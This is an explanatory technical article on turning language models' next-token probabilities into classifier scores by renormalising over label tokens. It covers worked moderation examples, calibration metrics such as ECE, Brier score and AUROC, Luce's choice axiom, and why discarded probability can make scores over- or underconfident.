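# Overconfident classifier scores from renormalised label-token probabilities in language models

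## From next-token probabilities to classifier scores

Given a piece of text, a large language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next. Developers train these models to continue text, but anyone who can read the probabilities can also use a model as a classifier, which sorts inputs into fixed categories. To find out whether a comment is toxic, a user asks the model to label it "toxic" or "safe", reads the probabilities of those two words, ignores every other word, and rescales the two probabilities so that they sum to 1.

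The result is often a poor estimate of the probability that the comment is toxic. Many of these scores lie close to 0 or 1, and the confidence they express is on average higher than the share of cases the model gets right. Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026), in *The Silent Vote*, attribute this to the rescaling itself, while other researchers point to later stages of training. Judging between these explanations requires knowing exactly what the procedure computes and how to measure whether a score is overconfident.

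### Tokens, logits and softmax

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At each position in a text the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. This number, the logit, can be positive or negative and has no upper limit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Writing z(v) for the logit of token v:

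p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary.

Exponentiating the logits makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum of the exponentials makes the values add up to 1. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, because adding the same number to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

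### The extraction procedure

Suppose a moderation team wants to label a comment "toxic" or "safe". The procedure has five steps.

1. Write a prompt that contains the comment, names the two classes and stops where the answer should begin.
2. Choose a label token for each class, here "toxic" and "safe".
3. Run the model once and read the raw label probabilities, meaning the probabilities of the label tokens in the full distribution over the vocabulary.
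4. Mask everything else, so that only the label tokens remain.
5. Divide each raw label probability by the label mass M, the sum of the raw probabilities of all label tokens. The quotient is the renormalised score.

The table shows a made-up example. Its last row stands for tokens that carry no information about the class, such as "The" or a line break.

| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Raw probability | Renormalised score |
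|---|---|---|---|---|
| toxic | 3.30 | 27 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| safe | 1.10 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| fine | 3.00 | 20 | 0.20 | none |
| harmless | 2.71 | 15 | 0.15 | none |
| offensive | 2.30 | 10 | 0.10 | none |
| all other tokens | various | 25 in total | 0.25 | none |

The label mass is 0.27 + 0.03 = 0.30, and the renormalised score for "toxic" is 0.27 / 0.30 = 0.90. Renormalising discards the other 0.70 of the next-token probability.

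Programmers often write the same calculation differently. In the version that Badhe and colleagues set out, the mask replaces the logit of every non-label token with minus infinity, whose exponential is zero, and softmax then runs over what is left:

score(l) = exp(z(l)) / Σ exp(z(k)), where the sum runs over the label tokens k only.

This looks like a different operation, since it never touches the raw probabilities. The two agree exactly. Write Z for the sum of the exponentials over the whole vocabulary, which is 100 in the table. Each raw label probability is exp(z(l)) / Z, and the label mass is the sum of the label exponentials divided by the same Z. In the quotient the two Zs cancel:

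p(l) / M = [exp(z(l)) / Z] / [Σ exp(z(k)) / Z] = exp(z(l)) / Σ exp(z(k)).

In the example, 0.27 / 0.30 equals 27 / 30. Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026) state this equivalence in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks* for the case where one token stands for each class. A class name of several tokens needs a product of token probabilities instead. With two labels, the formula simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), so the score depends only on d, the logit of "toxic" minus the logit of "safe". Here d is about 2.2.

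Small variations on this method are common. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) gave models descriptions of people from US census data and asked whether each person earned more than $50,000, with the answers labelled A and B. Their score is P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)), which they describe as the standard method in question-answering benchmarks. They asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, because models tend to favour one position in a list. *ReGround* (2026) applies the formula to log-probabilities from an API to rank passages by their relevance to a peer reviewer's comment. The paper calls the output "a calibrated relevance score", although no step in the formula compares it with outcomes.

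### Where label words came from

The practice grew out of fill-in-the-blank questions, also called cloze questions. In *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, Schick and Schütze (2020) used masked language models, which predict a missing word anywhere in a sentence. They paired a "pattern", which turns an input into a sentence with a gap, with a "verbalizer", which assigns each class a word from the vocabulary. For restaurant reviews, one pattern put "It was ___." before the review, and the verbalizer mapped one to five stars to "terrible", "bad", "okay", "good" and "great". A softmax over the scores of those five words alone gave a distribution over the star ratings. A follow-up paper, *Automatically Identifying Words That Can Serve as Labels for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2020), states that a verbalizer's word must fit the gap if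 and only if its class is correct. A verbalizer with one word per class leaves out other words that fit, such as "harmless" in a gap meant for "safe".

Before 2020, researchers had already used cloze questions to test what models had learned in training, and had prompted models with task descriptions and no labelled data. Schick and Schütze combined such prompts with a handful of labelled examples. With ten labelled restaurant reviews, their method reached 53% accuracy on the five-star task, while ordinary supervised training reached 21%, barely above chance.

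Schick and Schütze used the softmax over label words in training, adjusting the model until those scores matched the true labels of the small training set. When they used the trained models to label further data, they also divided the combined scores by a temperature of 2 to soften them, which would turn the 0.90 in the toxic example into 0.75. Most current users apply the formula to a model that hasn't been fitted to the task, so there is no particular reason to expect a score of 0.90 to mean a 90% chance of being correct.

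### Why people want a score

A model can also just write "toxic" as its answer, but for many uses a bare label is not enough. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, describes a moderation process in which automated classifiers flag items that may break the rules, and platforms either remove those items automatically or send them to human moderators. Deciding where automatic removal begins requires a score to set a threshold on, which a bare label doesn't provide. LLaMA Guard, a safety model, writes out the word "unsafe" and the codes of the rules a text breaks. Praharaj and Kasundra (2025) argue in *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* that its lack of confidence scores makes it hard for moderators to set thresholds or put the most urgent cases first. *Granite Guardian* (2024), which documents IBM's family of safety models, describes the usual remedy as a softmax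 over two tokens, one for the unsafe class and one for the safe class.

Whether an inflated score does harm depends on how it is used. Suppose an undetected error costs ten times as much as a human check that would have caught it. A check is then worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds 10%, so the team should automate every decision with confidence above 0.9. But if the classifier is right in only 75% of the cases it scores at 0.95, each automated decision in that group costs as much as 2.5 checks on average, rather than the half a check implied by the score. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) built a moderation system around this kind of cost calculation. They based the cost of a review on the reviewers' time and the cost of an error on the customers a company would lose. They trained a separate small model to predict whether the language model's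 label was correct, using the raw label probabilities and other signals, rather than applying the threshold directly to those probabilities.

Other uses need only the order of the scores. A team with enough staff to check exactly 5% of the answers takes the lowest-scoring 5%. Any rescaling that preserves the order selects the same answers, so overconfidence is harmless to this team unless it changes the order. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) studies this setting with a model that grades solutions to mathematics problems. Its baseline is the renormalised probability of YES against NO, because a single sampled verdict loses most of the ranking information. The order can also be wrong. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a model can be more confident where people disagree more, so that disputed content such as satire or reclaimed slurs never reaches a human reviewer.

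Graders that give marks on a scale use the numbers as label tokens. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) has a judge rate summaries from 1 to 5, applies a softmax to the logits of the five digit tokens alone, and takes the average rating, weighted by probability. Safety researchers do the same on a scale of 0 to 100. In an example from *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a judge with 60% on "30" and 40% on "40" gives a mark of 34. Averaging is meant to keep the judge's uncertainty in the mark, but if nearly all the probability is on one number, the average is almost exactly that number and averaging gains nothing.

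### Calibration and overconfidence

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often its predictions are correct. In the standard example, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017), we expect 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 to be correct. As a formula, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

Confidence here means the score of the class that the classifier picks, so a "toxic" score of 0.10 counts as confidence of 0.90 in "safe". Some authors, including Cruz and colleagues, instead define calibration on the positive class, so that one in ten comments with a "toxic" score of 0.10 should be toxic. For two classes, the definitions are closely related but can give different measured values, and it is not always clear which one a paper uses.

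Overconfidence is the amount by which average confidence exceeds accuracy. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) tested seven models that classify images together with text, using two safety benchmarks and 15 wordings of the prompt. They computed the score with a softmax over the two label logits. For a prompt of middling quality, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points across all 14 combinations of model and benchmark.

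Numbers like these are not enough to establish that the rescaling causes overconfidence, because Guo and colleagues also found it in image classifiers, whose softmax covers all the classes and so discards no probability.

A reliability diagram shows how closely scores match frequencies. It groups cases into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal, and overconfident ones lie below it. The diagram does not show how many cases each bin contains, so a large dip may come from only a dozen comments.

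Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |accuracy of bin − average confidence of bin|.

Take 100 invented comments that fall into two bins.

| Comments | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.95 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
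| 40 | 0.60 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.10. Average confidence is 0.81 and accuracy is 0.71, so overconfidence is also 0.10. The two figures are equal because both bins are overconfident. If one bin were underconfident, its gap would still add to the ECE but would reduce the measured overconfidence.

### Scoring rules and ranking

ECE evaluates groups of cases. The Brier score evaluates each prediction by the squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 or 0), then averages these squared differences. A "toxic" score of 0.90 gets a penalty of 0.01 if the comment is toxic and 0.81 if it is safe. Cross-entropy, also called negative log-likelihood, uses the negative logarithm of the score for the true class, so the same two penalties are 0.11 and 2.30. If the score is 0.99 and the comment is safe, the Brier penalty is 0.98 and the cross-entropy penalty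 is 4.61. As the score for a wrong prediction approaches 1, the Brier penalty never exceeds 1, while the cross-entropy penalty grows without limit. Estienne and colleagues therefore prefer cross-entropy when errors have serious consequences.

Both measures are proper scoring rules, which means that reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty. If 70% of comments like this one are toxic, a score of 0.70 has an expected Brier penalty of 0.21. Exaggerating the score to 0.90 raises the expected penalty to 0.25, even though the toxic label is usually right.

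The resulting probabilities can be worse than a constant guess. A classifier that assigns 0.5 to every input has a cross-entropy of 0.69. In the experiments of Weng and colleagues, the middling prompt had a higher cross-entropy than that in all 14 combinations. Estienne and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a small Llama model used without adaptation. Its choices of class beat chance, but on four of five datasets its probabilities had a higher cross-entropy than always reporting how common each class is.

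AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking as the chance that a random toxic comment has a higher "toxic" score than a random safe one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Some papers instead compute AUROC for correct against incorrect answers, to test whether confidence separates the two. Any transformation that keeps the order of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, so it cannot detect overconfidence. It can also hide differences that matter in use. Gulati and Wunder prove that, for a given error rate, AUROC depends only on the share of errors caught, averaged over every possible share of answers reviewed, from 0 to 100%. With one of their models, AUROC did not establish a difference between the YES/NO score and another score computed from the model's internal activations. When 5% of answers were reviewed,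 the activation-based score caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors.

### Why ECE alone can mislead

Replacing every confidence in the 100-comment example with 0.71, the overall accuracy, lowers the ECE from 0.10 to 0. The new scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for telling the group with 85% accuracy from the group with 50%. As a result, the Brier score worsens from 0.187 to 0.206, and the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers falls from 0.70 to 0.5.

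Weng and colleagues saw this with real data. They averaged each input's score over the 15 prompts, which gave an ECE of 0.109 on one benchmark and 0.163 on the other. A constant score of 0.403, the share of unsafe items in the training data, is within 0.03 of the true share on both benchmarks, so its ECE is far lower. But its AUROC is necessarily 0.5, compared with 0.73 for the averaged score. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes a related problem with easy tasks. If a model is right 96% of the time, a constant confidence of 0.97 gives an ECE of 0.01.

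Bins can also hide errors. If a bin contains 50 comments with confidence 0.82 and accuracy 0.92, and 50 with confidence 0.88 and accuracy 0.78, its average confidence and average accuracy are both 0.85, so the gap vanishes. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) lists this cancellation among the method's weaknesses. The number of bins also affects the result, though sometimes only slightly. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a comparison of calibration across languages, recomputed ECE with 5 to 25 bins and found the same pattern each time.

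That comparison also shows that a relatively good Brier score can accompany poor calibration. Llama 3's results in Chinese had the worst ECE of any language, 0.42, but nearly the best Brier score outside English, 0.20. A model that is almost always wrong at a steady confidence of about 0.42 would have roughly these scores, with an ECE near 0.42 and a Brier score near 0.42 squared, or 0.18. Brier scores are therefore safest for comparing methods on the same model and the same cases.

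Researchers disagree about the role of calibration metrics in evaluation. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, want them excluded from performance evaluation. They regard ECE and related metrics as diagnostic tools for developers, and argue that only proper scoring rules can show which of two systems has better probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, want a calibration figure next to every benchmark result, having found none in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different questions. Average confidence minus accuracy directly measures whether label scores overstate accuracy, which is a question about calibration. But a fall in ECE is weak evidence that a correction has improved the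 scores unless the Brier score or cross-entropy falls as well.

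## What dividing by the label mass changes

In the made-up moderation example, the model gives "toxic" a raw probability of 0.27 and "safe" 0.03, so the label mass M is 0.30 and the renormalised score for "toxic" is 0.90. Dividing by M is the ordinary formula for a conditional probability:

P(next token is "toxic", given that it is a label) = 0.27 / 0.30 = 0.90.

Dividing by the label mass conditions on the next token being one of the two label words. This excludes continuations such as "harmless", which may be evidence about the comment. Conditioning on the comment being toxic or safe would change nothing, because every comment is one or the other. The 0.90 is the probability of a particular label word, given that the model produces one of the two. A moderator wants the probability that the comment is toxic, and the arithmetic alone doesn't guarantee that the two probabilities match.

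### What stays fixed and what moves

Renormalising multiplies every label's probability by 1/M, which is 3.33 in the example. This doesn't change the odds between labels, which here are nine to one both before (0.27 to 0.03) and after (0.90 to 0.10). The label with the highest raw probability still has the highest score, so the classifier's predictions and accuracy don't change.

Dividing by the label mass M raises confidence whenever M is below 1, with no gain in accuracy. That alone doesn't make the renormalised scores overconfident, because the raw label probabilities may have been too low. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, computed ECE from both kinds of score for five small instruction-tuned models on five benchmarks, with five prompt wordings each. The two versions differed by 0.149 on average, or by 0.114 when the same rule for reading the model's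 answer determined both confidence and correctness. A published ECE is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which kind of score was used.

The ranking of cases can change too, because M varies from one case to the next. Take two comments:

| Comment | Raw "toxic" | Raw "safe" | M | Score for "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

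B looks more toxic than A by raw probability, but renormalising reverses that order. A team that reviews only the most suspicious comments would therefore pick different ones depending on which score it used, and AUROC could go up or down. Renormalising is certain to preserve the ranking only if the label mass M is the same for every case.

With two labels, the score is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), the logistic function of the difference d between their logits. A difference of 1 gives a score of 0.73, 3 gives 0.95, and 4.6 gives 0.99. (A later section explains how training and prompts make differences of that size common.) The score does not depend on any other token's logit. If the logit of "fine" rose from 3 to 6 and all other logits stayed the same, the probability of "fine" would rise to 0.83 and that of "toxic" would fall from 0.27 to 0.06, but the renormalised score for "toxic" would still be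 0.90.

Dividing by the label mass also removes information about the overall level of the two label logits. In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that logits of 20 and 18 give the same probabilities, 0.88 and 0.12, as logits of 30 and 28. If the logits of all other tokens stay the same, the second pair has a far larger label mass, but the score doesn't change.

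All of this holds for one run of the model on one prompt, where masking a token after the run leaves the odds between the others unchanged. Most prompts list the permitted answers, so adding or removing a class changes the model's input and therefore its logits and the odds. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested this in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model, measuring the probability of each option named in the prompt. Adding one option typically changed the odds between the right answer and its strongest rival by a factor of two to three.

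### The argument for overconfidence

If masking preserves the odds between labels, any inflation has to come from what the masked tokens would have contributed. Spelled out, the argument that renormalising causes overconfidence runs like this:

1. The model puts some of its probability on tokens that are not labels.
2. Part of that probability is evidence about the class.
3. This evidence favours the rivals of the top label more than the kept labels do.
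4. So the score of the top label is too high.

Strictly speaking, some probability always falls outside the labels, because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. The next section covers measurements of how much falls outside them in practice.

Discarded probability is evidence about the class when it falls on a token such as "Harmless", but probability on "The" or a line break mostly reflects how the model formats its answers. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that the total probability on the labels depended more on whether the model had understood the task than on its general uncertainty. The researchers had supposed that a model might express such uncertainty by moving probability away from all the labels at once. Normalising significantly improved calibration for a Mistral base model, so in that setting, at least, a low label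 mass was mostly noise.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that the discarded evidence favours the rival labels, which is the easiest step to miss. Badhe and colleagues write that masking "systematically overestimates the posterior probability of the remaining targets". It can't overestimate all of them at once, because the renormalised scores and the correct class probabilities both sum to 1. If one label's score is too high, another's must be too low. Their opening example doesn't support the claim either. In it, a model assigns probability to "thrilling" as a description of a text but has to choose between "Joy" and "Sadness", so masking discards that probability. But "thrilling" is surely closer to joy, so if "Joy" is already ahead, discarding that evidence makes its score too low.

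Three cases show how much depends on this. In each, "toxic" has a probability of 0.27, "safe" has 0.03, and the other 0.70 lies on words that clearly indicate one class or the other. The label mass is therefore 0.30 and the renormalised score for "toxic" is 0.90 in all three cases.

| Discarded probability | Means toxic | Means safe | Total for toxic | The score of 0.90 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
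| Splits like the labels | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.90 | correct |
| Leans to the rival | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.41 | too high by 0.49 |
| Leans to the top label | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.95 | too low by 0.05 |

Here "correct" means only that the score matches what the whole next-token distribution implies. The model may still be wrong about the comment.

The general rule follows from the same addition. Write c for the renormalised score of the top label, and s for the share of the discarded probability that belongs to its class. The raw probability of the top label is cM, and reassigning the discarded probability adds s(1 − M) to it:

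corrected score = cM + s(1 − M)

overstatement = c − corrected score = (c − s)(1 − M).

The score is too high exactly when s is smaller than c. A small label mass makes the error larger but does not affect whether the score is too high or too low.

It is sensible to leave out uninformative tokens such as "The", because giving half of their probability to each class would pull every score towards 0.5 for no reason. Leaving them out is equivalent to splitting their probability between the classes in the same proportion as that of the informative tokens. In the original example, "offensive" (0.10) counts towards "toxic", "fine" (0.20) and "harmless" (0.15) count towards "safe", and the remaining 0.25 is uninformative. The corrected score is then 0.37 / 0.75, or 0.49, compared with 0.90 from renormalising over the two labels.

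This formula also gives the best reason to take the overconfidence argument seriously. When c is 0.99, the discarded evidence has to favour the top label by more than 99 to 1 to avoid lowering the score. Scattered synonyms and half-synonyms are unlikely to favour one label that strongly, and a score of 0.99 can be too low by at most 0.01. We should therefore expect overstatement among cases with extreme scores and a substantial amount of informative discarded probability, though the direction of the error is much less certain among cases scored at 0.6.

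Badhe and colleagues report scores for 20 comments from a toxicity dataset, before and after applying their correction, which counts tokens similar in meaning to each label. In 18 of them, the corrected score is closer to 0.5, as the argument predicts. One comment falls from 0.910 to 0.636. In the other two, the score moves away from 0.5, from 0.547 to 0.590 and from 0.295 to 0.200. Badhe and colleagues present these comments as illustrations of the problem, so 18 out of 20 probably overstates how often the correction moves scores toward 0.5.

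### How large the error can be

Because s is a share, it lies between 0 and 1. Putting those two values into the formula for the corrected score gives its limits:

cM ≤ corrected score ≤ cM + 1 − M.

The lower limit applies if all the discarded probability belongs to the other labels, and the upper limit applies if it all belongs to the top label. The renormalised score can therefore be too high by at most c(1 − M) or too low by at most (1 − c)(1 − M). In the toxic example, the corrected score lies anywhere from 0.27 to 0.97, so the 0.90 could be too high by up to 0.63 or too low by up to 0.07.

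A range that wide is of little use to a moderator, but it narrows as M grows. If the labels hold 0.95 of the probability, a score of 0.99 can't fall below 0.94, however one reassigns the remaining 0.05.

The same calculation can start from an observed error and find the label mass needed to explain it. Suppose a classifier is right in only 60% of the cases it scores at 0.99. The overstatement is 0.39, so discarded probability can account for all of it only if 0.99 × (1 − M) is at least 0.39, which means M is about 0.61 or less. That limit assumes all the discarded probability belongs to rivals. If only half does, M must be about 0.20 or less. If the classifier's label mass is 0.95, most of the error must have some other source, and no method of counting synonyms will remove that part.

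Likewise, discarding probability can't raise average confidence by more than the average amount discarded. Weng, Li and Martin's middling prompt, described in the previous section, produced overconfidence of 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points. If the predicted labels stayed the same, discarded probability could explain the low end of that range only if the average label mass was about 0.83 or less, and the high end only if it was about 0.66 or less.

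However, reassigning probability can change the predicted label. It does in the toxic example, where the words that mean "safe" add up to 0.38 against 0.37 for "toxic". Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when this is impossible. Surface form competition, the division of probability among strings with the same meaning, can total at most 1 − M. If 1 − M is smaller than the gap between the two most probable labels, no reassignment can reverse their order.

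In their example, a person wants to submerge themselves in water, and the options are a whirlpool bath, at 0.55, and a puddle, at 0.35. Even if the remaining 0.10 all went to the puddle, it would reach only 0.45, so the bath would still be more probable. Renormalising gives the bath 0.61, and its corrected score must lie between 0.55 and 0.65. In a case like this, the discarded probability can hardly affect the confidence or the prediction.

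Wiegreffe and colleagues tested a hypothesis from earlier work by Holtzman and colleagues that synonyms take probability from the *correct* answer and so make models look less accurate than they are. Where the correct answer already ranks first, its score would then be too low. Researchers in the two literatures expect different errors from the same discarded tokens, which is possible because the amount of discarded probability doesn't determine which answer it belongs to.

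### Very small label masses

Suppose the model is about to open its answer with "Based on the comment", and gives "toxic" a probability of 0.0009 and "safe" 0.0001. The label mass is 0.001, so the renormalised score is 0.0009 / 0.001 = 0.90. A model that gave "toxic" 0.90 and "safe" 0.10 would get the same score. In the first case, the corrected score could be anywhere from 0.0009 to 0.9999. In the second, no probability is discarded, so it stays at 0.90.

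The first score might be worthless, because which of two very improbable words is less improbable could depend largely on how often each begins a sentence, and only slightly on the comment. But a low raw probability doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the relevant information. When Ma and colleagues asked a LLaMA-2 model to name a president, the most probable first token, which begins "Barack", had a probability of only 0.377 because many other names were also correct. Similarly, if a model nearly always begins with a full sentence, the relative probabilities of "toxic" and "safe" can still be a sound basis for classifying the comment.

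Karmakar and Chatterjee's most extreme result is an example of this. When Mistral-7B classified the sentiment of film reviews with an altered instruction about the output format, the ECE was 0.891 for raw probabilities and 0.066 after renormalising. Dividing by M can only raise confidence, so the raw scores must have been far too low, averaging roughly 0.1 at most while the model was right about nine times in ten. Most of the probability lay outside the labels, but the labels' relative probabilities were still a good guide to accuracy. A small M is a reason to check a score against outcomes, but M can't be recovered if only the renormalised score is stored.

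### The assumption behind proportional shares

Renormalising is equivalent to dividing the discarded probability among the labels in proportion to the probability they already have. In effect, it gives 0.135 of the 0.15 on "harmless" to "toxic" and 0.015 to "safe". This rule has a long and fairly respectable history in the theory of choice, though few people would accept it when it is described this way.

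In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom about how people choose among options. As Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020) put it in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, the probability of choosing option a from a large set A equals the probability that the choice falls within a smaller set B containing a, times the probability of choosing a when only B is on offer. With the vocabulary as A and the labels as B, this is 0.27 = 0.30 × 0.90. The axiom implies that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available, a property known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Luce also proved that if every option has some chance of being chosen, the axiom holds exactly when the choice probabilities have the form of a softmax. A softmax over the label tokens alone therefore gives the probabilities with which a chooser who obeyed the axiom would pick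 each label if only the labels were available.

Luce regarded the axiom as a "canon of probabilistic rationality", and it is a reasonable default for distinct options, but it fails when options are near-duplicates. The economist Gérard Debreu raised the problem in 1960, and Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) credit him with identifying the main shortcoming of Luce's model. *The Physics of Traffic and Regional Development* (2013) gives the standard illustration, in which a traveller drives half the time and takes a red bus and a blue bus, which run at the same hour, 25% of the time each. Then the blue bus goes out of service. The axiom keeps the odds of car to red bus at two to one, so it predicts that the traveller now drives with probability 2/3 and takes the red bus with probability 1/3. A real traveller would take the red bus in place of the blue one, and the split between car and bus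 would stay at one half each.

Discarding tokens is the same operation as withdrawing the blue bus. The car and the red bus are the labels, M is 0.75, and the renormalised score for the car is 0.67 when it should be 0.50. This overstatement of 0.17 is the largest the bound c(1 − M) allows, because all of the discarded probability should have gone to the red bus.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, argue that preferences between texts can't satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because almost any message has others that are virtually equivalent to it. In their example, someone equally likely to prefer dogs or cats chooses between "dog" and "cat". Under IIA, adding "feline" to the list reduces the predicted probability of "dog" from 1/2 to 1/3, although the person's preferences haven't changed.

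Rajput and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option in a list. They first gave it two options, the right label and its strongest rival, and then added a paraphrase of the rival. Averaged over 547 difficult cases, the probability of the right label fell from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas Luce's axiom predicts a fall to about 0.49. The paraphrase received 0.124, nearly all of it from the rival.

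With these averages, masking the paraphrase in the longer list and renormalising would give the right label 0.640 / 0.876, or 0.73. When the paraphrase was never on the list, Jev gave the right label 0.656. The proportional rule would therefore overstate Jev's confidence by about 7 points, which is the direction of error that the overconfidence argument requires. This is close to a direct test of the rule, but it covers only one model, which isn't a text generator.

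The axiom doesn't explain every failure with duplicated options, though. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (Ahmmed and Tuhin, 2026) reports a test in which a small decision model was given a customer's question about credit card fees. With four options, the correct option had a probability of 0.911, and an irrelevant option about finding cash machines had 0.030. Adding five paraphrases of the cash machine option reduced the correct option's probability to 0.169. If the original logits had stayed fixed and each paraphrase had received the same logit as the cash machine option, softmax would have reduced it only to about 0.79. The rest of the drop came from changes in the logits, because this model processes all the options together and the duplicates altered how it scored each of them.

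For the part that comes from softmax, Ahmmed and Tuhin estimate how many near-copies each option has and subtract the logarithm of that number from its logit, so that six copies count as one. They also note that dividing all the logits by a constant, as temperature scaling does, can't correct a ranking that duplicates have distorted. With label scores, the copies are among the masked tokens, so correcting for them requires searching those tokens, which Badhe and colleagues attempt with Semantic Softmax.

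### When renormalised scores are calibrated

Renormalising can be defended for a particular collection of texts. A model trained on enough of that text should have learned how often each word comes next in it, and conditioning on a subset of words doesn't make correct probabilities wrong.

Let q be the model's full list of next-token probabilities for a text. Suppose the model is fully calibrated, meaning that each token v comes next in a fraction q(v) of the texts for which the model produces q. The proof that renormalising preserves this calibration has three steps.

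1. Of the texts with the list q, a share q(toxic) continue with "toxic", and a share M continue with one of the labels.
2. Keep only the texts that continue with a label. Among these, the share that continue with "toxic" is q(toxic) / M, which is the renormalised score.
3. Different lists can lead to the same score. But if "toxic" follows in 90% of each group of texts, it also follows in 90% of the groups combined.

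Suppose that, among texts for which a model gives the same list of next-token probabilities, each token comes next as often as its listed probability. Then, among texts where a label comes next, a renormalised score of 0.90 for "toxic" is right 90% of the time. Calibrating each token's probability separately doesn't guarantee this, because the score divides one probability by a sum of several.

The assumption of calibration has some basis. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) cite strong evidence that base models, which have had no training beyond predicting text, are typically calibrated for the next token. They also stress that calibration depends on the distribution of texts being evaluated, and that their theory needs the relevant property to hold on each test dataset separately. A model that is well calibrated over its training text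 as a whole may therefore be poorly calibrated on moderation prompts.

A labelled test set also differs from the sample in the proof because it includes comments whose next word is neither label. Suppose the model produces the list in the toxic example for 100 comments, and the list is perfectly calibrated. The next word is "toxic" in 27 of them and "safe" in 3, so the score of 0.90 is correct for those 30. In another 45, the next word is "fine", "harmless" or "offensive". A test set includes all 100, because human annotators assign one of the two classes to every comment, whatever its next word. If the annotators agree with the writers, 37 of the 75 comments whose next word reveals the class are toxic, which is a frequency of 49%, although the score is still 0.90.

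The sample in the proof also gives most weight to texts with a high label mass. A text with M = 0.9 is 900 times as likely to continue with a label as one with M = 0.001, while a test set counts each of them once. The score carries over from the proof's sample to the test set only if, among texts with the same list q, whether a text continues with a label word is unrelated to its class. This means that the discarded probability must split among the classes in the same proportions as the label probability.

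The proof still fails if the annotator's label is treated as the true next token. A label then follows every prompt in the test set, so a model that was fully calibrated on it would always have a label mass M of 1. If M is clearly below 1, the model isn't fully calibrated on that test set, and how well its renormalised scores match the annotators' labels has to be measured.

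## The probability that falls outside the labels

Whether renormalising makes a score too high depends on which class the discarded probability favours. In the made-up moderation example, 0.70 of the probability lies on tokens other than "toxic" and "safe", and we can decide what those tokens mean. With a real model, someone has to look at the tokens. They vary, and many have nothing to do with the comment.

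### What the discarded tokens stand for

| Kind | Example | Evidence about the class? |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling, casing and spacing variants | "Toxic" | Yes, as good as the label itself |
| Synonyms | "harmless" | Yes, but weaker for near-synonyms |
| Narrower terms | "racist" | Yes, if the class covers the term |
| Hedges | "mixed" | Yes, for a score nearer the middle |
| Refusals | "Sorry" | Only indirectly |
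| Openings and formatting | "The", a line break | Usually none |
| Answers to a different question | "C" | None |

Probability that falls on variants of a label is the easiest to deal with. A model's vocabulary usually has separate tokens for "Yes" and "yes", and for the same word with a space in front. *TabSHAP* (2026), a method for explaining a language model's classifications, adds up the probabilities of such variants before renormalising. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) does the same for "yes" and "no", and discards every other token as an "illegal" answer.

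A leading space can greatly change the label mass. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a published prompt that ends in "Output:" on a small Qwen3 model. The permitted answers held about 0.000002 of the probability when written without a leading space, and 0.997 with one. Adding up each label's variants doesn't always change the score, though. If "toxic" and "safe" lose the same proportion of their probability to capitalised forms, including those forms leaves the odds between them unchanged.

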